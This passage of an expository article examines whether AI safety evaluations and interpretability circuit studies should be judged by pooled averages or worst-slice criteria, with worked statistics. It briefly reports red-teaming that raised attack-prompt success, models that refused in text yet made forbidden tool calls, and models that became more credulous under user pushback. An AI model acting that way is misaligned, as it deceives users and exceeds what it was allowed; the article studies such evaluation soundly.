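| 30% | 84% | 24% |

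The rule compares point estimates and ignores their uncertainty, so it separates good regions from bad ones poorly. With four equal regions and the same effect everywhere, each region has an 82% chance of passing, but the chance that all four pass is less than 45%. Best and colleagues call both kinds of rule "problematic", those that require a positive effect and those that require a percentage of the overall effect.

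International guidance is less rigid. EMA's *ICH guideline E17 on general principles for planning and design* (2017) took effect in Europe in June 2018. According to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*, the guideline outlines five approaches to regional sample size, including preserving a share of the overall effect. *Basic Considerations for the Consistency Evaluation Based on ICH E17 Guideline* advises researchers to judge consistency descriptively, using several criteria rather than a formal test or a single fixed rule. For trials without a control group, one criterion is whether a region's response rate falls within the confidence interval for the overall rate. This flexibility avoids rejecting a drug because one region had poor results by chance, but it also makes it possible to choose the criteria after seeing the results.

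For a safety evaluation, a fixed floor is usually better than a share of the average, because a model could pass a floor that moves with the average by doing worse in other categories. In the example with ten harm categories of 100 prompts each, suppose the lower bound of the one-sided 95% interval for the pooled rate must be above 95%, and the observed rate in each category must be at least 90%. A model with a true rate of 97% in every category passes about 95% of the time, compared with 43% when every category must score at least 95%. A model with a true rate of 80% in one category and 97% in the others passes less than 1% of the time.

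Observed scores that meet the floor do not prove that every true rate exceeds 90%. A model at exactly 90% in one category and 97% in the others passes about 47% of the time. To show at the 5% level that a category exceeds 90%, the evaluator can allow at most four harmful responses in 100. The model at 97% in every category would stay within that limit in all ten only 13% of the time. With 400 prompts per category and the same significance level, it would pass more than 99% of the time.

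### The worst subpopulation of a given size

All these criteria need a list of slices. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) instead measures how badly a model could perform on any group that makes up at least a share α of the data. The evaluator chooses the attributes that may define a group, such as age, race or prompt length, but does not need to divide them into slices.

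Let μ(Z) be the expected loss for cases with attributes Z. In a safety evaluation, this could be the probability of a harmful response. The worst-case result is the average of μ(Z) over the share α of the data where it is highest. Finance researchers use the same quantity, called conditional value-at-risk, to measure the average loss in the worst outcomes. Li and colleagues calculate it as

W(α) = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)]/α },

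where E is the average over the data. The best η is the cut-off that separates the worst share α from the rest.

If task family is the only attribute in the invented evaluation, the worst 10% of the data is the stalking family, with a harmful-response rate of 8%. The worst 20% is stalking and half of hate speech, with a rate of 6%. At α = 100%, the rate is the pooled 3%. Raising α from 10% to 100% therefore moves the measure from the worst-slice criterion to the pooled criterion.

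The evaluator can also fix the largest acceptable loss and find the smallest α that meets it. With a limit of 5% harmful responses, the smallest α in this example is one-third. At the observed rates, any mixture of families that makes up at least a third of the prompts meets the limit, while some smaller mixtures do not. Li and colleagues call this smallest α a certificate of robustness, and a lower value is better.

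With many attributes, the evaluator has to estimate μ(Z), because they observe only whether one response to each prompt was harmful. Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes, calculate the worst-case average on separate data, and correct for errors in the predictions. Selecting the worst individual prompts would not work. In the invented evaluation, the worst 3% would be the 30 prompts with harmful responses, so their harmful-response rate would be 100% by construction.

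An evaluator can choose α based on the groups they want to protect. Li and colleagues used a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied much more between combinations of age and race than either attribute alone suggested. To protect patients aged 50 or older of every race, they set α to 5%, the share of the smallest such group. The guarantee then covers every group of at least that size that the chosen attributes can describe. The evaluator can still miss failures in smaller groups and in groups defined by attributes they left out.

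## Applying the criteria to safety evaluations

The criteria described so far can lead to opposite verdicts on the same responses. Suppose a developer sends a model 200 harmful requests in each of six task families and allows at most 5% of responses to be harmful. The results (again invented) are below. Doxxing means publishing someone's private details to harm them.

| Task family | Harmful responses | Rate | Upper bound |
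|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 4 of 200 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Drugs | 5 of 200 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Burglary | 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Harassment | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Forgery | 4 of 200 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Doxxing | 14 of 200 | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| All | 36 of 1,200 | 3.0% | 3.9% |

The last column gives exact one-sided 95% bounds. The usual approximation, 1.64 standard errors above the estimate, is close for the pooled rate (3.8%) but too low for the families. It gives 4.3% for drugs and just under 5.0% for harassment, so both would pass.

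### One data set under every rule

| Rule | Result | Verdict | Claim that the rule tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pooled upper bound is below 5% | 3.9% | Accept | The average over an even mix of the families meets the limit |
| Every observed rate is at most 5% | Doxxing at 7.0% | Reject | Every family met the limit in this sample |
| Every upper bound is below 5% | Three families above | Reject | Every family's true rate meets the limit |
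| No family is significantly above 5% | p = 0.13 for doxxing | Accept | No family has been shown to miss the limit |
| Every partially pooled estimate is at most 5% | Doxxing at 5.6% | Reject | The best guess for every family meets the limit |
| The pooled upper bound is below 5% and every observed rate is at most 10% | 3.9% and 7.0% | Accept | The average meets the limit and no family did very badly in this sample |

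Of the three families that fail on their upper bounds, doxxing fails because its harmful response rate is high, while drugs and harassment fail because they have too few prompts. A family with 200 prompts can have at most four harmful responses and still pass. If the developer had sent 400 prompts per family and seen the same rates, only doxxing would have failed. With 200 prompts per family, a model whose true rate is 3% in every family would pass all six tests about once in 2,000 evaluations.

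The rule that rejects only a significant excess errs in the other direction, by accepting families that exceed the limit. A family must produce at least 16 harmful responses in 200 for the excess to be significant at the 5% level, and a family with a true rate of 7% does so only about a third of the time.

A heterogeneity test alone is not enough to accept or reject the model. Here it gives p = 0.015. Fisher's exact test of doxxing against the other five families gives p = 0.001, or 0.006 after a Bonferroni correction for six families. The model therefore almost certainly handles doxxing worse than the other requests, but the data are not enough to tell whether its true rate there is above 5%.

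With partial pooling, the estimated standard deviation of the families' true rates is 1.6 points, and the estimate for doxxing falls from 7.0% to 5.6%. The probability that doxxing meets the limit is then about 27%. This verdict depends on how the standard errors are calculated. The figures above use the overall rate. If each family's own rate is used throughout, the heterogeneity test gives p = 0.15 and the estimate for doxxing falls to 3.4%, which would meet the limit.

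The developer has therefore shown that the model meets the limit on an even mix of these requests, but not that it does so in every family. A retest of doxxing on 400 new prompts, with at most 20 harmful responses allowed, would resolve most of the doubt. Doxxing would fail the retest 93% of the time if its true rate of harmful responses were 7%, and about 1% of the time if the rate were 3%.

### When a misuser can choose the category

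If the slices are different routes to the same harm, such as languages or ways of disguising a request, someone who wants to misuse the model can try them all and keep the one that works. The relevant rate is then the worst slice's, however good the average is.

If the slices are different harms, most misusers already know which harm they want to cause. Someone who wants to publish an ex-partner's address will ask about doxxing, and the model's good record on burglary won't protect the victim. The average describes how the model behaves toward someone who asks about all six subjects equally often, which few people do.

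Misusers can also try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, at least one of m attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^m. With ten attempts, this probability is 52% for doxxing and 14% for burglary. With 50, it is 97% and 53%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model often answers the same request in the same way, but a limit of 5% per prompt still offers little protection against a persistent user, even in the better families.

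A skilled attacker will also search within a slice for more effective prompts. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark report from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Techniques that worked on one AI system often worked less well on others. A worst-slice rate measured with fixed prompts may therefore be far lower than the rate an expert can achieve.

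If hₖ is the harm done by one harmful response in slice k, the expected harm of an attempt is θₖhₖ, so the slice with the highest rate may not be the most dangerous. A single limit on the rate for every slice makes sense only if the harms are about equally grave. If the limit for doxxing is 5%, a harm 100 times as grave would need a limit of 0.05%.

### When an average is enough

Pooling is most justified when the mix of use is known, nobody can exploit a weak slice, and the harms are minor and alike. A retailer's customer-service chatbot that is sometimes rude might meet these conditions. The expected number of rude replies is the number of conversations times Σ wₖθₖ, so one more rude reply about deliveries and one fewer about refunds cancel out. A worst-slice criterion would add the risk of rejecting a good chatbot, with little benefit to the retailer.

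With the invented data, the pooled rate would exceed 5% only if doxxing made up more than 58% of requests. A developer with reliable usage data could rule that out. But letting low rates in some slices offset a high rate in another also assumes that it doesn't matter who bears the harm. If the slices were languages, the speakers of one language would receive most of the rude replies, and better service for everyone else would not make up for their worse treatment.

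American guidance on evaluations allows for both criteria. In January 2026, NIST released a draft of voluntary practices, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior" and its recommendation that evaluators consider reporting item-level results alongside aggregates. The Princeton researchers argue that evaluators should also report the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity, because averages can hide how severe the failures are.

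They also point out that two AI agents with the same accuracy can fail differently, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. Developers can fix or block a known set of failing tasks. Failures concentrated in doxxing are bad for the people affected, but they are therefore easier to correct than the same number spread over all six families, provided that someone checks the results for each slice.

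### How AILuminate grades models

MLCommons tests chat models on 12 hazard categories, with 12,000 private prompts per language in the official test. Suppliers had to spread their prompts evenly over the hazards, so each hazard has about 1,000. The score is the percentage of responses that violate the benchmark's policy, and most grades depend on the ratio of this score to a reference system's score.

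| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating responses |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

The overall grade pools all responses, and each hazard receives its own grade on the same scale. *AILuminate* says the overall grade is meant to help non-technical users make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy or release a system, while the hazard grades show the system's strengths and weaknesses. It does not describe a rule for lowering the overall grade when a hazard grade is poor.

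A system can therefore be Good overall and Poor on one hazard. Suppose the reference system gives violating responses to 2% of prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, and another system has the same rate in 11 of them but a rate of 13% in the twelfth. Its overall rate is 2.9%, or 1.46 times the reference, which is still Good. In the twelfth category its rate is 6.5 times the reference, which is Poor. A buyer whose users might ask about that hazard needs the grade for that hazard.

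The reference combines the two best-scoring systems that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons takes the higher of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard, which makes the hazard grades somewhat more lenient. If one system scores 1% and 3% on two hazards and the other scores 3% and 1%, both average 2%, but the reference is 3% on each hazard. The reference will change as small open models improve, so a grade of Good does not correspond to a fixed rate of harm.

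Results for individual slices are also harder to interpret because MLCommons assigns each violation to the hazard of the prompt. If a prompt about defamation draws a response that contains no defamation but helps with a crime, the violation still counts under defamation. According to *AILuminate*, the largest source of error is the automatic grader, which flags many harmless responses. The resulting uncertainty can span several grades, although the reference system's score has the same bias, which offsets part of the error.

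### How developers' system cards reach a verdict

Developers present some results by category but usually judge a new model by comparing it with earlier ones. The next table shows part of Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and the older Claude Mythos 5. The figures are shares of harmless or appropriate responses. In the API columns, the model ran without a system prompt, while on claude.ai it had one with safety instructions.

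| Test | Mythos 5, API | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests, all 16 policy areas | 97.09% (±0.20) | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) |
| Single requests, child safety | 100% | 99.90% (±0.15) | 99.98% (±0.05) |
| Single requests, suicide and self-harm | 99.67% (±0.22) | 99.30% (±0.34) | 100% |
| Conversations, child safety | 89% (±5) | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Conversations, suicide and self-harm | 54% (±14) | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

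Anthropic called the results "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. It said that in longer conversations the model generally performed in line with the older model but did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. It added that the claude.ai system prompt and the additional safeguards it applies in production helped close these gaps.

A worst-slice criterion would need a separate floor for each risk area, because Anthropic grades the conversations in each area by a separate rubric and warns against comparing scores across categories. If a single floor of 95% were applied to every row, Fable 5.1 would fail three of the five tests on the API and one on claude.ai, though the interval for the claude.ai result includes 95%.

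The interval for conversations about suicide and self-harm is about as wide as one from 50 independent conversations. That is too wide to tell whether the rise from 54% to 60% is real, let alone whether the model meets a floor. Anthropic generated the 160 conversations about influence operations from 16 scenarios, ten from each, so they are probably not independent.

Comparing a model with earlier models sets no fixed minimum, so results could decline slightly with each release while every model still passes as comparable to the one before. In its earlier card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found the model comparable to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also disclosed that the rate of harmful responses to single requests on the API rose from 2.9% for Mythos 5 to 5.3% for Fable 5.1.

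OpenAI also judges GPT-6 Astra by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI states that Astra responds more safely to challenging requests, in high-severity scenarios and when acting as an agent. It calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that the model got better at handling unsafe requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. This resembles a worst-slice criterion because neither measure may get worse, but the two measures are kinds of error rather than categories of harm.

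For requests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI gives a single refusal rate of 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on average, but attackers and defenders would both want to know which kind of trick accounts for most of the other 8.5%. OpenAI later added to the system card's alignment section that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

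Readers can rarely redo such analyses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models. Only one harm-rate measure in them included the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine disclosures gave the information about related prompts that readers need to interpret the result. Kaur proposes that developers publish these figures separately for each harm category, along with an upper confidence bound.

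### Two studies that pooled to gain power

Researchers also pool results because single slices are often too small to show anything. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refrain from harmful actions. They gave six models tools for jobs such as querying patient records, across six regulated fields, and tried to get the models to misuse the tools. In many cases, a model refused in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway.

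Cartagena and Teixeira's main comparison was between a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. For each model and prompt, they pooled the results from all fields and scenarios. They compared the prompts in pairs for each of six models, and 16 of the 18 tests remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. With about 252 runs per group, the tests had 80% power to detect differences of 10 to 13 percentage points. A test within one field would have had about 42 runs per group and could have detected only differences of about 30 points or more. They therefore treated the results for single fields and scenarios as exploratory.

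Those exploratory results show how much the averages leave out. The table gives the share of runs with no forbidden tool call under the neutral prompt.

| Model | All six fields | Worst field | Best field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 49% (infrastructure) | 98% (employment) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 17% (infrastructure) | 50% (employment) |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 12% (education) | 48% (employment) |
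| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 7% (infrastructure) | 57% (employment) |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 2% (education) | 51% (employment) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 5% (infrastructure) | 43% (legal) |

A company that wants Claude to manage its servers should pay more attention to the 49% than to the 80%. Each field's figure comes from about 126 runs of only seven scenarios, each repeated 18 times with small changes. Even if all runs of a scenario had the same outcome, leaving only seven independent results per field, the gap between 49% and 98% would still be about 2.5 standard errors. The difference is probably real, but the 49% figure is much less precise than it would be with 126 independent runs.

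Cartagena and Teixeira write that no model reverses the order of difficulty of the fields, but their own figures contradict this. GPT-5.2 did better on infrastructure (38%) than on finance (26%) or pharmaceuticals (16%), whereas the models on average did worse on infrastructure than on the other two. All six models did best in employment and legal work.

Pooling also mixed runs with and without tool use. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs, and such runs count as safe. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe in between 11% and 24% of runs, so most of Claude's lead came from using tools less often.

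The study's limited statistical power matters most for its null result. Software that blocked forbidden calls did not significantly reduce any model's attempts to make them, and the largest difference was 4.5 points. Cartagena and Teixeira correctly conclude that they could not detect a deterrent effect and that a small one may exist.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) used the models as slices. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated. A simulated user then contradicted the answer and asked the model to reconsider. Jittham used a single pooled test for the main hypothesis, that this pushback made the models call more reviews genuine, and treated the tests of single models as exploratory.

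The pooled increase should be 11.2 percentage points, not the 12.8 reported in the paper. Every model judged the same number of reviews, so the pooled increase must equal the average of the six models' increases, which were 4, 11, 11, 12, 14 and 15 points. The reported test statistic of 5.72 also fits 11.2 better than 12.8. The corrected increase is still highly significant, so the error does not change the conclusion.

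All six models moved in the same direction, and the change was significant in five. The exception was GPT-4.1, with an increase of 4 points (95% interval −1 to 9). It had little room to increase because it had called 92.5% of the reviews genuine before anyone contradicted it. Jittham did not correct the five significant results for the number of tests. Holm's correction would leave four of them significant, and Bonferroni's would leave two.

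These results support a claim about the average of six models. They do not show that every model becomes more credulous under pressure, and someone who uses only GPT-4.1 learns little from the pooled figure. It is still informative that all six models moved upwards, because this would happen in only 1 of 64 studies if contradiction had no effect and the models were independent. However, the models judged the same reviews, so their errors may be related.

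### Rare harms and clean runs

The most serious harms may be so rare that an evaluator sees none. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True rate | Clean run of 200 | Clean run of 520 | Clean run of 2,100 | Prompts needed to bring the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 59% | 12% | About 3,000 |
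| 0.01% | 98% | 95% | 81% | About 30,000 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A run with no failures is strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but such a run would also be unsurprising at a rate of 0.1%. The exact 95% upper confidence bound after n prompts with no failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 520 prompts, it is 0.57%.

Dividing the prompts into slices weakens the evidence for each slice. If the invented evaluation had found no failures in any of its six families, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.25% for the pooled prompts but 1.5% for each family. The 1.5% bound is the relevant one if a misuser can choose the family. Meeting the 0.05% limit for a harm 100 times as grave as doxxing would require testing about 6,000 prompts in that family with no failures.

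The same problem affects AILuminate's highest grade. With about 1,000 prompts per hazard, a system earns Excellent on a hazard if it gives no more than one violating response. Even if it gives none, the upper bound on its violation rate is 0.3%, three times the 0.1% in the grade's definition.

Comparing two models is harder still. Kaur calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect that a new model has half the harm rate of an old one. When the old model's harm rate was 1%, power ranged from 15% for the smallest suite, with 250 prompts, to 59% for the largest, with 2,100. At that rate, 80% power at a one-sided 5% level would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. When the old model's rate was 8%, half of the suites reached 80% power.

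These figures depend only on the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so they do not measure the quality of the suites. Two of the eight suites do not measure how often a model gives harmful responses, because XSTest measures refusals of harmless requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. But the calculation applies to any slice of the same size. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, the power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% in one hazard is about 36%.

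Kaur also calculates how much a clean run should change an evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator is deciding between a rate of p and a rate of p/2, a clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. With 520 prompts, this factor is 0.07 for p = 1%, which cuts the odds about 14-fold, and 0.77 for p = 0.1%, which changes them little.

The largest acceptable factor depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and both rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the factor must be 0.01 or less. Reaching 0.01 takes 915 clean prompts for p = 1%, about 9,200 for 0.1% and about 92,000 for 0.01%.

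All these numbers hold only for independent prompts. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts give only as much information as about 270 independent ones.

More demanding attacks can provide evidence that additional prompts cannot. Suppose a team of experts would get a harmful response from an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and from an acceptable one in 10% (Kaur's illustrative figures). One campaign with no harmful response then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe rather than acceptable by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same reduction takes about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the experts adapt each prompt to the previous response.

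The calculation works only if the team would succeed much more often against an unsafe model than against an acceptable one. Developers can measure the team's success rate against a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur finds that they almost never report it. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a failed attack reflects a safe model or a weak team.

Even very large tests are too small for some slices. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot even halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. In that case, Kaur would have the developer state that clean runs cannot certify the category and name the other evidence it relies on.

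## Applying the criteria to circuit studies

Circuit researchers rarely run short of prompts, so their results depend more on how they average the scores and which prompts they average over than on how many prompts they use.

### Two ways to average faithfulness

Faithfulness compares a circuit's logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, with the full model's. For a set of prompts, researchers can average the logit differences for the circuit and for the model, then divide the circuit's average by the model's (the ratio of means). They can also divide for each prompt and then average the percentages (the mean of ratios). The two methods can give very different results.

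| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 400% |
| Average | 3.05 | 2.60 | 160% |

The ratio of means is 2.60/3.05, or 85%, while the mean of ratios is 160%. The full model's preference on the fourth prompt is only 0.2 logits, so dividing by it turns a small gap into a large percentage. The circuit is further from the model on the first prompt (1.0 logits) than on the fourth (0.6 logits).

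The choice between the two averages is a choice of weights. If mᵢ is the full model's logit difference on prompt i and cᵢ is the circuit's, then

Σcᵢ / Σmᵢ = Σ (mᵢ / Σmⱼ) × (cᵢ / mᵢ).

The ratio of means is therefore a weighted average of the single-prompt percentages. Prompts on which the model has the strongest preference count most, and prompts it gets wrong receive negative weights. The mean of ratios weights all prompts equally.

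Miller and colleagues measured how much the choice between the ratio of means and the mean of ratios matters for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The original study of the circuit reported 87% using the ratio of means, and Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios gives substantially higher values. The middle half of the scores on single prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and they urged researchers to report both the average and the worst case.

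Errors that cancel can also produce an average near 100%. A circuit that scores 60% on one template and 140% on another averages 100%, although it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on either. A worst-slice criterion with limits of 80% and 120% would reject it on both templates.

### Testing circuits on variants of their task

Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scores consistently higher when the name to be predicted comes second in the opening clause than when it comes first. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives figures for each name order, using a different circuit for the same task and model. An automated method built this circuit from the 5% of connections between components that seemed to matter most. The circuit's faithfulness was 73% on a mix of both orders, 76% when the predicted name came second and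 40% when it came first. With a floor of 70%, it passes the pooled criterion and fails the worst-slice one.

The simple average of 76% and 40% is 58%, so the pooled score of 73% gives most of the weight to the easier order. One likely reason is that the model's preference is stronger in that order.

The main experiment tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another. Rai and colleagues used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks:

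- predicting the indirect object;
- entity binding, such as recalling which object is in which box;
- addition;
- sequence completion, which means continuing a repeated list.

The researchers wrote 32 variants that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. They then compared a circuit found on one variant with a circuit found on another, testing both on the first variant's test prompts.

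To avoid mistaking noise for failure, the researchers measured a noise floor for each variant. They resampled its 200 test prompts twice, recorded the absolute difference between the two faithfulness scores, repeated this 2,000 times, and took the 95th percentile of the differences. The noise floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. A transfer counted as a failure only if the borrowed circuit fell short by more than the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

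| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer works both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Noise in the test prompts explains few of these failures. Of the 272 transfers among the 136 pairs, 100 failed, whereas noise would produce about seven failures at most if no borrowed circuit were truly worse. But the noise floors don't account for error from the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant's prompts shared only 58% of their combined connections, so some failed transfers may reflect unstable discovery instead of different mechanisms.

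A failed transfer also shows heterogeneity between variants, but the borrowed circuit may still score above an acceptable minimum. In one entity-binding pair, the borrowed circuit scored 92% and the variant's own circuit scored 98%. The transfer failed because the gap of 5.9 points just exceeded the noise floor of 5.3, but 92% would satisfy most evaluators. Among the seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions, three of the 14 borrowed circuits scored above 90% and the other 11 scored below 80%.

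These results support slice-level acceptance, and the noise floors help evaluators plan for it. If errors are roughly normal, a noise floor of 5.6 points corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points, so 200 prompts are enough to estimate a typical variant's faithfulness to within about 4 points. For the noisiest variant, the margin is about 15 points. Rai and colleagues excluded one further pair because its noise floor was about 122 points. In one of the pair's variants, the model's logit difference was almost the same with everything ablated as with everything intact, which left almost no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. An evaluator should report such a slice as untestable, not as a pass.

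Another of their experiments shows a limit of the worst-slice criterion. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition scored 92% on addition and −17% on entity binding. A circuit of the same size found on an even mix of the two tasks scored 92% on addition and 70% on entity binding, so it would pass a floor of 70% in both slices. But nearly all its connections were also in the circuits found on each task separately, with 28% in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. Passing in every slice therefore does not show that a circuit uses the same mechanism in each.

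The researchers suggest grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random.

### Correct answers and errors

Prompts can usefully be divided by whether the full model answers correctly, as well as by wording. A circuit that explains the model's behaviour should also reproduce its mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the original hand-made circuit and circuits from three automated methods on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the correct answers.

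| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same choice as the model when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-made circuit has a pooled agreement of 98.8% because the model errs on fewer than 1% of the prompts. A rule that always picks the right name would score higher, at 99.1%, even though it explains none of the errors.

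Researchers can find a mechanism behind the model errors that a circuit fails to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues added the outputs of selected attention heads at 63 combinations of head and word position to the hand-made circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the model's 225 errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on its correct answers. Random additions of similar structure reached at most 41.3% on the errors. The circuit matched the model on 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so pooled agreement rose by only about 0.1 points, and someone judging circuits by that figure would hardly notice the improvement.

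Part of the gap in agreement between errors and correct answers can reflect difficulty. Models often make errors when two answers score almost equally, and small changes can then easily alter their choice. The researchers therefore compared errors with correct answers for which the scores were equally close. In one test of Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a circuit agreed with the model on 54.9% of errors and 80.0% of all correct answers, but on only 46.7% of the close correct answers. Comparing them this way removed the gap in that test, but the gap remained for all the indirect-object circuits.

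A small gap also doesn't show that a circuit is good. For a small model that completes Python documentation, changing the ablation method reduced the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%. An evaluator should set a minimum for each slice instead of limiting the difference between them. The slices are easy to define fairly because the full model's answers are known before anyone tests a circuit.

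### Why single prompts make poor slices

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give good reasons not to go further and require every prompt to reach the floor. They studied GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks, including choosing a singular or plural verb, and measured unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1. On one verb prompt, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27. Larger circuits for the same prompt reached about 80, although adding more of the model should bring a circuit closer to the full model.

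The extreme scores came mostly from prompts where the full model's behaviour was weak, like the fourth prompt in the invented example, and where the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than elsewhere. Finding a separate circuit for each prompt did not remove the extremes, so averaging over dissimilar prompts was not the main cause.

According to Wu and colleagues, the pattern arises because the connections' contributions grow unevenly. When a prompt elicits a strong response, the most important connections contribute much more than usual, while the minor ones contribute only slightly more. When the response is weak, the minor connections left out of the circuit make up a larger share of the total, so the circuit looks worse in percentage terms even if it contains the right parts.

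They call the variation between prompts "largely benign", whereas Miller and colleagues found it concerning. Dividing by small numbers explains scores of thousands of percent, but not why circuits choose a different name from the model on most prompts the model gets wrong, because the agreement rate of Zhang and colleagues does not divide by the model's logit difference. An evaluator who cares about single prompts can therefore require a minimum agreement rate within each slice, or limit the gap in logits, instead of setting a floor for each prompt's percentage.

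For templates, the same study supports slicing. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits. On the verb task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They conclude that a circuit covering a whole task may be unattainable. A template is a natural slice for a circuit study, but the number of possible templates is unlimited. Even if the 15 templates of the indirect-object study were a random sample and all passed, up to 18% of all templates could fail (1 − 0.05^(1/15), at 95% confidence). Researchers pick templates by hand, so the true share could be higher.

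### Searching for the inputs that a mechanism explains

If a proposed mechanism fails on some inputs, researchers can narrow the claim to the inputs where it works. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) automate the search for these inputs. They start from a hypothesis that the model stores a certain variable in a certain place. To test it, they run the model on two inputs, copy the activations at that place from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted result.

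The method links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. It then searches for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible pairs are linked, and trains a classifier to recognise further inputs of the same kind. Li and colleagues applied it to three tasks:

- A version of GPT-2 small, trained on a logic puzzle, had to evaluate "(A and B) or C". A candidate location for the answer had an accuracy of about 78%. The well-explained inputs were mostly those where "A and B" was false, so that C alone decided the answer. The location evidently stored C and not the full answer.
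- Gemma-2-2B read ten statements about people and objects and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the statement by its position. Only 24% of pairs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last.
- Llama-3.1-8B had to recall the language spoken in a city. The proposed location had an accuracy of 14.3% overall and about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities.

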